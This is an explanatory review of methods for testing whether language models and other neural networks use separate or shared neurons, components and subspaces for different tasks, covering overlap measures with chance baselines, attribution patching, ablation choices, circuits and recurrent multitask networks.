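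Wu and Zhu warn that saturated lists and unequal sample sizes (90 to 1,800 messages) may have inflated the overlaps. The eight lowest overlaps all involve the 2024 edition of the mathematics competition AIME, for which there were only 90 messages. A small sample may have missed some latents, but the 2025 edition also had 90 messages and its overlaps did not show a similar drop. Wu and Zhu add that the number 50 may be an artefact of repeated token positions, of messages that vary in only a few directions, or of failed SAE training. They call for frequency-weighted overlaps and a comparison with random sets of the same size.

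### Comparing the most important dimensions

A dimension can be active during a task without affecting the answer, so many researchers rank dimensions by their estimated effect on the answer and compare only the top of each task's list. Two tasks share a dimension if it ranks near the top for both. Fixing the length of the lists prevents saturation and also determines the simple chance level. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the top 0.1% of neurons with a positive effect on each task, for which the formula gives a chance level of 0.0005.

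Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, avoid pooling in a different way. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they select the 10% of a model's components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) with the highest importance scores. A component goes on the task's list if it is selected for at least half of the prompts. Across five language models and six tasks, the average overlap between two tasks' lists was 0.56. The same procedure with individual neurons gave overlaps near zero for almost every pair of tasks.

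A component list can contain more or less than 10% of all components. The median list covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, and each component on it was selected for at least half the prompts. It must therefore contain between 9% and 18% of all components, and two lists of that size would have an overlap of 0.05 to 0.10 by chance.

However, this calculation treats all components alike, while one of Li and Subramani's two importance measures strongly favors MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, these blocks make up more than 93% of the lists. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, along with 208 attention heads. If two tasks each used 22 random MLP blocks and one random head, their expected overlap would be about 0.68. An overlap of 0.56 would therefore not show that the tasks share more blocks than chance predicts. MLP blocks make up a smaller share of the lists in the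 other models, so this effect may explain less of the overlap there. Li and Subramani's ablation tests compare each list with random components matched in both number and type, and the same matching would give a better chance level for overlap.

The overlap also depends on how importance is measured. Li and Subramani's two measures gave lists of dimensions for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than the 0.56 between different tasks under a single measure. A high overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect which dimensions the measure tends to select.

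A low overlap may also arise because the task lists leave out neurons that the tasks share. The median task list covered only about 4% of the neurons selected as important for a single prompt, and two tasks could share some of the rest, which were selected less consistently.

### How evenly tasks use one dimension

Lists force a yes-or-no answer for each dimension. A more gradual measure asks how many tasks a dimension effectively serves. If *aₜ* is the dimension's activity or importance in task *t*, the effective number of tasks is

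$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t a_t\right)^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

The effective number of tasks has the same form as the participation ratio and equals the Treves-Rolls measure multiplied by the number of tasks. It is 1 for a dimension active in only one task and 10 for a dimension equally active in ten. A dimension active on 50% of tokens in one task and 1% in nine others has an effective number of 1.4, although it would probably appear in a pooled list as shared by all ten. Fractional task variance, a related measure, compares how much a unit's activity varies in each of two tasks.

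Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) show in *SharedSAE* that this measure can have a very high chance level. They compared models instead of tasks, training an SAE in which four language models share one set of 32,768 latents. They measured how evenly the models use each latent with two balance scores, which were 3.88 and 3.90 out of a maximum of 4.

To find the chance level, they sorted each model's latents into ten groups by how often the model used them, and shuffled the latents within each group. Each position in the dictionary then combines four unrelated latents that their models use at similar rates. Across 100 shuffles, the scores averaged 3.65 and 3.43. The real scores were higher than those from any shuffle, but most of their apparent strength comes from matching usage rates, which the shuffle preserves.

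The same shuffle is more informative about individual tokens. Of the 128 strongest latents in each model for the same piece of text, about 59 were shared by all four models. After shuffling, about three were shared. If every latent were equally likely to be selected, the expected number would be less than 0.00001, so assuming equal likelihood greatly underestimates how often common latents coincide by chance.

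Even with a threshold on frequency, a small sample can make a dimension look specialised. Ognev and colleagues called a latent specific if only one model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the latents that looked specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did in a sample of 100,000, while 36% were shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92% of the latents that all four models shared in the smaller sample were still shared in the larger one.

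### Angles between subspaces

All of these measures compare dimensions one at a time, so rotating the code can change the result. Principal angles compare whole subspaces and do not depend on the axes. A researcher first finds a subspace for each task, such as the one spanned by the directions with the most variance. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Each angle of zero means the subspaces share a different direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means a direction in one subspace is perpendicular to the entire other subspace.

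The overlap expected by chance depends on how large the subspaces are. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that random subspaces of only a few dimensions, in a residual stream of about 4,000, meet at an average angle of 88.7 degrees. But two 900-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 1,000 dimensions must share at least 800 dimensions, whatever the tasks are.

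*Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) gives an example of tasks with large overlap but clearly different activity. For each of several image-recognition tasks, the researchers kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. All the principal angles between these subspaces were practically zero, yet a linear boundary could separate the tasks' activations. One possible reason is that a 99% cutoff includes many weak directions, which count as much as strong ones. Another is that two tasks' activations may vary along the same directions around different averages, which principal angles usually ignore.

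*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) notes that angles can also mislead by seeming large between similar subspaces, so it compares each angle with the angles between a fixed subspace and random directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 87 degrees from a given ten-dimensional subspace, so an angle of 60 degrees would be far smaller than expected by chance.

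Even a shared subspace might carry different information in each task. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this by moving activity between tasks in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they searched for a small subspace that carries the answer. They then took the activity that "6+8=" produced in the combined subspace for addition and months, and put it into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. Similar transfers from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. This is better evidence of a shared function than a small angle between subspaces, because it shows that activity from one task can produce the predicted answer in another.

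### Clusters of similar units

A researcher can also look for modules without naming any tasks in advance. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how similarly each pair of units in a layer behaves, then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, *Q*:

$$Q = \sum_c \left( w_c - s_c^2 \right)$$

The similarities between pairs of units are first scaled to add up to 1. For each cluster *c*, *w* is the total similarity of pairs with both units in the cluster, and *s* is *w* plus half the total similarity of pairs with only one unit in the cluster. If similarity did not depend on the grouping, the expected value of *w* would be *s*².

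Suppose four units form two pairs, and each unit resembles only its partner. Each pair then has *w* = *s* = 0.5, so *Q* is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5²), or 0.5. If all four units were equally similar, splitting them into pairs would give a *Q* of −0.17, and the best grouping would be a single cluster, with a *Q* of 0. A unit shared between groups resembles units in several clusters, which tends to lower *Q*.

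Because the search picks the best of many possible groupings, it can find a positive *Q* even in random similarities. Lange and colleagues therefore compared 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits with 500 untrained ones. All had two hidden layers of 64 units. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, raised *Q* more than the other training methods they tried, although they had expected it to spread functions over more units and lower *Q*. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near copies of one another. A high *Q* can therefore reflect redundancy without showing that the clusters do separate jobs.

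The clusters also depended on the similarity measure. Lange and colleagues used some measures based on how units respond to inputs and others based on how units affect the output. Measures of the same kind mostly gave similar clusters, but the two kinds gave very different ones. Much of the agreement among the output-based measures was already present in untrained networks. Because *Q* groups units, it can miss modules that lie along other directions.

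### A protocol for comparing two tasks

To compare two tasks, a researcher should take the same number of tokens from each, spread over a similar number of separate texts, then measure each dimension's density in each task and compute the weighted overlap. Importance scores can replace densities if the question is which dimensions affect the answer.

The measured overlap needs a lower and an upper reference value. For the lower value, the researcher groups the dimensions by type and by how often they are active on unrelated text, then shuffles one task's densities within each group. This keeps generally active dimensions active in both tasks but removes any more specific link between the tasks. Grouping by the tasks' own densities would preserve much of what the overlap measures, as happened with the balance scores in *SharedSAE*. For the upper value, the researcher mixes the two tasks' texts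 and splits them randomly in half, which shows how much overlap to expect when the tasks don't differ.

An overlap near the lower reference value gives no evidence of sharing beyond what is explained by how often the dimensions are active overall, and an overlap near the upper value gives no evidence that the tasks use the dimensions differently. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several activity thresholds and sample sizes. If the gap between the overlap and its reference values changes a lot, they need to report the threshold and the amount of data with any claim about sharing.

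## Do language models use different neurons for different tasks?

Comparing which neurons are active during two tasks cannot show whether the tasks use different neurons, because an active neuron may not affect the answer. For example, when a model adds two numbers, a neuron may be active simply because the text contains digits. Researchers can find out which neurons a task uses by ablating them, but a large model can have over two million neurons, and ablating them one at a time would take too long. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects first.

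### Estimating a neuron's effect on the answer

The usual method, attribution patching, compares two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron *i*, it estimates how much the answer depends on the neuron having its value from the original prompt instead of its value from the alternative:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

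Here *z* is the neuron's value on each prompt, and the margin *m* is how much higher the model scores the original prompt's answer than the alternative's. The last factor, the gradient, is how much *m* changes per unit change in the neuron's value.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5.0 on both prompts. Its score is 0 because its activation doesn't change. Another neuron has an activation of 0.2 on the alternative prompt and 0.5 on the original, with a gradient of 2. Its score is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, although it is much less active than the first. A third neuron goes from 0 to 4 with a gradient of 0.05. It scores only 0.2 because the answer hardly depends on it.

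The method assumes that the gradient is constant between the two values, which is false when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons are both at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, and the margin equals their sum, capped at 1. On the original prompt the sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect, and both score 0. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so each neuron scores 0.5.

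### What each kind of ablation removes

Researchers can check the estimates with real ablations, but the result depends on the value they substitute for the neuron's activation. The table shows how much each kind of ablation would change the activations of three hypothetical neurons on the original prompt.

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Average text | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Replacement from alternative |
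|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value on all text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| High on all arithmetic | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Differs between the prompts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing a neuron can give later layers values outside their usual range and harm the model even if the task doesn't use that neuron. Similarly, zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruined the model, but setting them to their average values did not.

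Replacement avoids this problem but leaves the second neuron unchanged. The model may need that neuron to treat the prompt as arithmetic at all. Replacement and attribution patching both miss it, because its value is the same on both prompts.

Ablation can also miss redundant neurons. In the example with two redundant neurons, ablating either one leaves the margin at 1, and only ablating both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that the model uses neither. Even when an ablation harms the model, the ablated neurons may be only some of the ones the model uses for the task. Researchers can test for this by replacing the activations of all the other neurons and checking whether the model still performs the task.

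### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues used attribution patching to compare 46 tasks in four domains. The eight language tasks covered grammatical agreement, categories of words and plurals of invented words. The 20 formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and Python code. The nine physical tasks included predicting whether an object would float, and the nine social tasks included judging how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers chose these domains because neuroscientists have linked each to a different network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have never been tested in brain studies.

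The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, it selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% when they came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. Across the six models, same-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as cross-domain overlap.

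They then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model ran a second task, setting each neuron to its value on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy on the second task fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the results by domain, with overlaps in percent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

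| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own domain's tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence for separate neurons is clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning. Ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and vice versa (a double dissociation). Ablating social neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by 7.9 points, but ablating other domains' neurons also lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, and neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

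The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the overlap within domains would be about 11% and the accuracy loss about 19 points. Some formal tasks are also near duplicates, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words.

In one example of this dissociation, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set 5% of its neurons to zero, choosing neurons involved in language, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead zeroed the same share of neurons involved in physical reasoning, it wrote grammatically but drew the wrong conclusions.

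### Could the prompts explain the grouping?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so they might share neurons only because their prompts are similar. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, first by neuron overlap and then by several measures of prompt similarity. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The highest-scoring measure of prompt similarity, based on sentence embeddings, scored 0.39, and one based on Qwen2.5-32B's word embeddings scored 0.04.

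They also used regression to test whether tasks in the same domain overlapped more when prompt similarity was held equal. Same-domain tasks overlapped more under all four measures of similarity, but the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14 standard deviations) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Prompt similarity therefore seems to explain only part of the grouping.

The form of the answer may still influence which neurons are listed for each task. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, so a neuron that favors number words in general could appear on all nine lists. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt template. Comparing yes-or-no tasks from different domains would help separate the effect of the answer's form from that of the type of reasoning.

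As another control, Han and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the same tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6, with borderline significance. They conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and much older. An early checkpoint of one of the six large models would be a better comparison because it would differ from the finished model only in its training.

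### Sharing far above chance

A diagram in the paper shows the domains as almost completely separate. It uses overlaps rescaled so that each task's overlaps add up to one, and it shows only links above 5%. All the percentages above and the statistical tests use the raw overlaps.

The 3.0% overlap across domains is about 60 times the chance level of 0.05%. In a model with two million neurons, two random lists of 2,000 would share about two neurons. A 3.0% overlap means that two lists share about 117, and the 12.9% overlap within a domain means about 457. The paper describes different domains as "largely distinct", but that description also fits tasks within one domain, because about three quarters of one task's list differs from another's.

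Random lists of neurons are a lenient baseline, because some neurons may affect almost any answer. Han and colleagues give no chance level that accounts for such neurons. Their permutation test shuffles the domain labels. It shows that overlap is higher within domains than across them, but not how much overlap to expect across domains.

The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers select. The next table shows their results at four thresholds and the overlap expected by chance. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the four domains.

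| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Chance (%) | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. The higher chance level explains little of this, since subtracting it from both figures raises the ratio only to 1.5. In the ablations, replacing 5% of the neurons lowers scores in other domains by 16.6 points, so many of them matter to several domains. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, but those further down the ranking are much less so.

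### What the other neurons may be doing

The 46 lists together contain at most 4.6% of a model's neurons, so at least 95% of the neurons are on no list. Many of these could be active on every task, and even affect the model's answers, without contradicting these results. A neuron with the same value on both prompts scores 0 even if the answer depends on it, like the neuron that is high on all arithmetic. The researchers scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so a neuron that affects the answer only through its activity on an earlier token, such as the "15" in "86 + 15 =", gets no score.

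A model needs far more than 0.1% of its neurons to work normally; Szatkowski and colleagues put the figure at about 26% for Gemma 3 27B. Their figure comes from a different model and test than the 0.1% result, but it suggests that attribution patching finds the small group of neurons that determine which of two answers the model gives, while many others are needed for the rest of the computation.

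Like the scores, the main ablation can miss neurons that a task uses, because it also relies on values from the alternative prompt. If a language neuron has the same value on both versions of an addition problem, replacing one value with the other has no effect, so the neuron looks irrelevant to addition even if the model uses it. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, which change the values of such neurons. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy loss on the domain's own tasks and the second is the loss on other domains' tasks.

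| Domain of ablated neurons | Replacement | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation remains, so it doesn't arise merely because replacement leaves shared neurons unchanged. Zeroing the top language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points, which is good evidence that reasoning does not depend on those particular neurons.

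But zeroing causes much smaller losses within domains than replacement does. Zeroing the top physical neurons lowered performance on physical tasks by 3.7 points, compared with 14.9 for replacement. Han and colleagues explain that replacement both removes information and supplies evidence for the wrong answer. The small losses also suggest that the top neurons can strongly influence an answer without being essential to it, because other neurons carry enough of the same information for the model to answer most questions correctly.

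### Units chosen by their activity

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and measured the activity of each coordinate of the residual stream after every layer. They then used a t-test to select the coordinates whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences.

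Setting the top 1% of these coordinates to zero severely damaged the language of all ten models tested this way. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", for instance, the models produced gibberish. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left the continuation essentially intact. Zeroing even 0.125% of the selected coordinates clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

The approach worked less well for reasoning. To find units for mathematical reasoning, the researchers compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. In only three of ten models did zeroing these units harm performance on difficult mathematics problems more than zeroing random units did. For social reasoning, they compared activity on stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four of ten models. These mixed results are weak evidence that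 such units don't exist, because all the models had at most 13 billion parameters and the researchers used only one benchmark for each type of reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with the double dissociation for language, but AlKhamissi and colleagues selected for a different function than Han and colleagues did. AlKhamissi's group compared sentences to invented words, which picks out anything involved in reading meaningful text. Every task given in words needs this, so they say a model cannot perform any such task without its language units. Han's group found that reasoning survived the loss of the top language neurons. They had compared phrases such as "the key" and "the keys" to find neurons that help to choose between "is" and "are", which an arithmetic problem can do without.

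Some of the damage may be unrelated to language. Hanna and colleagues argue that selecting by activity tends to pick up outlier coordinates, which can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that zeroing these would harm the model on any task. A t-test does not favor a coordinate just for being large, because it divides the difference in activity by its variability. But it would still select an outlier that differs reliably between the two kinds of text, and a random set of coordinates is a poor baseline for a set that contains several outliers. Comparing the selected coordinates with random ones of similar magnitude would show how much of the damage outliers explain.

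Selection by activity can also make heavily shared units look separate. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in mathematics with the general version. For each subject and language, they selected the 1% of coordinates whose activity differed most between the two models. English mathematics shared 25% of its selected coordinates with Arabic mathematics and 68% with English science. Overlap between English and Arabic ranged from 21% to 31%, which Jin and colleagues describe as naturally disentangled. Random selection would give an overlap of 1%, so even the lowest figure is 21 times chance. The coordinates also differ much more between languages than between subjects, which suggests that they have more to do with the text's language than with mathematical or scientific ability.

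### Circuits that tasks share

Other researchers look for circuits, which include the connections between a model's parts. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that can perform a task when the researcher replaces everything else with values from the alternative prompt. Hanna and colleagues measure how well it does so by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

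Here *m* is the full model's performance, *m*_∅ is its performance when everything is replaced, and *m_C* is its performance when only the circuit keeps its original values. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, the faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 0.85. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, which ablating a few neurons cannot do.

Early work on circuits emphasised reuse across tasks. As Hanna and colleagues recount, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick showed in 2024 that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same mechanisms for two tasks that look quite different, working out who received an object and recalling the color of an object in a list. Hanna and colleagues found the same sharing in newer models and added a third task, keeping track of which box contains which item. The circuits for these three tasks had an average overlap of 0.27.

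They compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. For each task, they built a circuit by adding connections until its faithfulness reached 0.85. The circuits for most pairs of tasks overlapped little, with a median of 0.11, but this was still more than the roughly 0.005 to 0.015 expected by chance for circuits containing 1% to 3% of all connections. The median was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task, so there was little sign of a separate language network.

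Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. Neurons can still be specialised, because each block contains thousands of them and different tasks can use different ones. Han and colleagues found different neurons for each of the four domains, mostly in the same middle and late layers.

The disagreement about language tasks is harder to resolve. Han and colleagues found that language tasks shared about ten times as many neurons with one another as with reasoning tasks, while Hanna and colleagues found hardly any difference. The results may differ largely because the studies selected different amounts of the network. Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to contain enough connections to perform each task, whereas Han and colleagues' lists included only the most influential 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues expanded their lists to the top 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to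 overlap across them fell to 1.4, about the same as in the circuits (0.15 to 0.11).

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those are variants of matching a noun to "this" or "these". If different types of agreement rely on the same units, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports, the units used for these tasks will overlap more than those for a varied set would. Hanna and colleagues used more varied tasks and smaller models. Applying both methods to the same tasks and models would show which difference matters most.

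Hanna and colleagues did find a separation between tasks about form and tasks about use when they ran one task's circuit on another task. A circuit typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on the other task when both tasks were about form, and 14% when both were about use. When the tasks came from different groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. Even within a group, then, most of a task's performance depended on parts that the other task's circuit lacked. Circuits made of whole components, or of individual coordinates of their outputs, separated the two groups more clearly.

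### Attention heads whose role changes with the task

A component on the lists for two tasks may still do different work in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested this for attention heads, which move information between tokens. The prompts stated three facts about which points in a small network were connected, then asked the model about one of them. The facts stayed the same while the task changed.

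They edited the activations in an early layer to change the task without changing the text. They calculated the average difference between activations when the question was about fact 2 and when it was about fact 1, and added this difference while the question in the prompt was still about fact 1. They also made the reverse edit. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the edits changed all 512 answers that should have changed and none of the 512 that should have stayed the same. Random edits changed none of the answers.

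They then changed each fact in turn and measured how much the output of two heads in each model changed. After the edit from fact 1 to fact 2, the same heads switched almost entirely from responding to fact 1 to responding to fact 2. Fact 2's share of a head's total response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma's two heads and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen's.

A head's effect on later parts of the model can also depend on the task. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, Mohapatra and Bassett used the same stated facts for two tasks, one about a direct connection and one about a two-step path. They shifted an early head's output a fixed distance in a fixed direction. A later head responded more than twice as strongly in the direct-connection task as in the path task, but the response further along in the residual stream was about a fifth weaker.

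These changes in role are large, but the answer depends little on any one head. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one head's original output and left the rest of the edit in place, they undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Many other components must also have contributed to the switch, so ablating either head alone would have revealed little about its role.

A shared attention head is evidence that two tasks share a component, but not that they share a function. The functions may still be separable, because a head's output is a vector and the information each task uses may lie along a different direction within it. Neither listing shared heads nor ablating an entire head can distinguish these cases.

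## Can a network be modular when none of its neurons is specialised?

Two functions can share every unit of a layer and still be separable, just as two tasks can when they share an attention head. In the rotated two-unit code, silencing either unit cuts both functions' signals from 3 to 1.5, but silencing one function's direction removes only that function's signal.

This example is easy because we know the rotation. In a trained network, a researcher has to search for the directions, which may not exist. Saha and colleagues developed a method for this search and applied it to recurrent networks, image models and language models.

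### Three levels of modularity

The method multiplies a layer's activation vector *h* by a square matrix *Q* and splits the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks should contain what functions A and B need, and the third, the residual, contains everything else. To ablate A, the researchers set its block to zero and multiply by the inverse of *Q* to return to the network's own units.

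At the strictest level, *Q* is a permutation, which only reorders the units. Each block is then a set of units, so success means the network is modular at the unit level. At the next level, *Q* is orthogonal, so it rotates the activations without changing lengths or angles. Each block can then draw on every unit, but the blocks are at right angles to one another. At the loosest level, *Q* can be any invertible matrix that keeps stretching within a limit, and the blocks can meet at other angles. Saha and colleagues call the last two levels orthogonal and linear modularity.

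The loosest level can also separate directions that are not at right angles. Suppose A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.7, 0.7), 45 degrees away. No rotation can separate them, because removing A's direction also removes part of B, and removing the direction at right angles to B spares B but leaves part of A. An invertible map can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting that multiple of A's direction from the activation vector turns A's vector into (0, 0) and leaves B's at (0.7, 0.7).

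The smaller the angle, the more the map has to stretch some directions relative to others. The condition number is the greatest stretch divided by the smallest, so it is 1 for a rotation. Separating two directions takes a condition number of at least 2.4 if they are 45 degrees apart, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. Without a limit on the condition number, a map could separate functions whose directions are practically the same.

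Saha and colleagues score each separation with a double dissociation index, or DDI:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big)$$

Here Δ^sel is how far a task's accuracy falls when the researchers ablate its own block, and Δ^col is how far it falls when they ablate the other task's block. The index subtracts the larger of the two side effects from the smaller of the two intended effects. For the two-unit code, we can measure lost signal instead of lost accuracy. Silencing a unit removes half of each function's signal, so the index is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. Silencing a function's direction removes all of its signal and none of the other function's, so the index is 1 − 0, or 1. An index of 0 can also mean that neither ablation had any effect.

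For the recurrent networks, the researchers trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, one that had to produce task A's correct output from A's block alone and one that had to do the same for B. This makes each block sufficient for its task but does not directly optimise the effects of the ablations, so the ablations provide a separate test. The test is not fully independent, because every 100 training rounds the researchers computed a rough proxy for the index and kept the version of *Q* that scored highest.

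### Units in networks that learn many tasks

A recurrent network updates its activations at each moment from the current input and its previous activations, so it can remember earlier inputs. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks that neuroscientists use to study decisions and memory. In the Anti task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it has to respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input indicates which task to do.

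Each network used one of two activation functions. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU whose output is always positive. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1. Both kinds of network performed every task with more than 95% accuracy.

To find out whether individual units preferred one task, they used fractional task variance (FTV), which neuroscientists introduced in 2019 with a similar network:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) - \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) + \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

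Var_A(*hᵢ*) is the variance of unit *i*'s activity across trials of task A, measured at the end of the stimulus. A unit with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B has an FTV of 0.8. According to *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a benchmark of working memory in people and networks, a distribution of FTV over all units with two peaks, at −1 and 1, indicates two separate populations, while one peak at zero indicates that most units have no preference.

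FTV and density can give different results, because a unit that is active in both tasks but varies only during task A has an FTV of 1.

For Anti and DM1, the softplus network had the two peaks. Its average absolute FTV was 0.74, and 74% of its units counted as specialised, meaning their variance in one task was more than three times that in the other. The tanh network had a single broad peak near zero. Its average absolute FTV was 0.39, and 30% of its units counted as specialised.

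The tanh network could still have modules. The rotated two-unit code is perfectly modular, yet both of its units would also have an FTV of 0 if the two functions' signals varied equally.

### Shared steps instead of separate tasks

Earlier work gave some reason to suspect hidden modules in tanh networks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks trained on 15 related tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are states where the network would stay if its input did not change. A set of fixed points and the activity around them can perform one step of a task, and Driscoll et al. call this pattern a dynamical motif.

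One motif is a ring of fixed points that stores a direction. Each point stands for a direction, and the network stays near the point it reached when the stimulus ended. Several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring. Two tasks required remembering only which of two categories a stimulus belonged to, and they shared a pair of fixed points.

To test whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input that indicates the task in small steps, from one task's value to the other's, and tracked the fixed points. For the two category tasks, the relevant fixed point moved smoothly throughout, which suggests that both tasks used the same one. For a delayed response away from a stimulus and an immediate response towards it, the relevant fixed point jumped. This suggests that the two tasks used different fixed points, but the evidence is weaker than for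 the category tasks, because the fixed point might have moved smoothly if the input had been changed along another route.

In softplus networks, groups of units carried out the motifs. Silencing the group involved in delayed responses impaired performance on tasks with a delayed response but not on the others. In one of the impaired tasks, silencing this group hardly changed the fixed points while the stimulus was present but changed them greatly when it was time to respond. The modules therefore corresponded to steps that several tasks shared, rather than to whole tasks. This sharing persisted in networks nearly ten times as large and without noise, so a shortage of units does not explain it.

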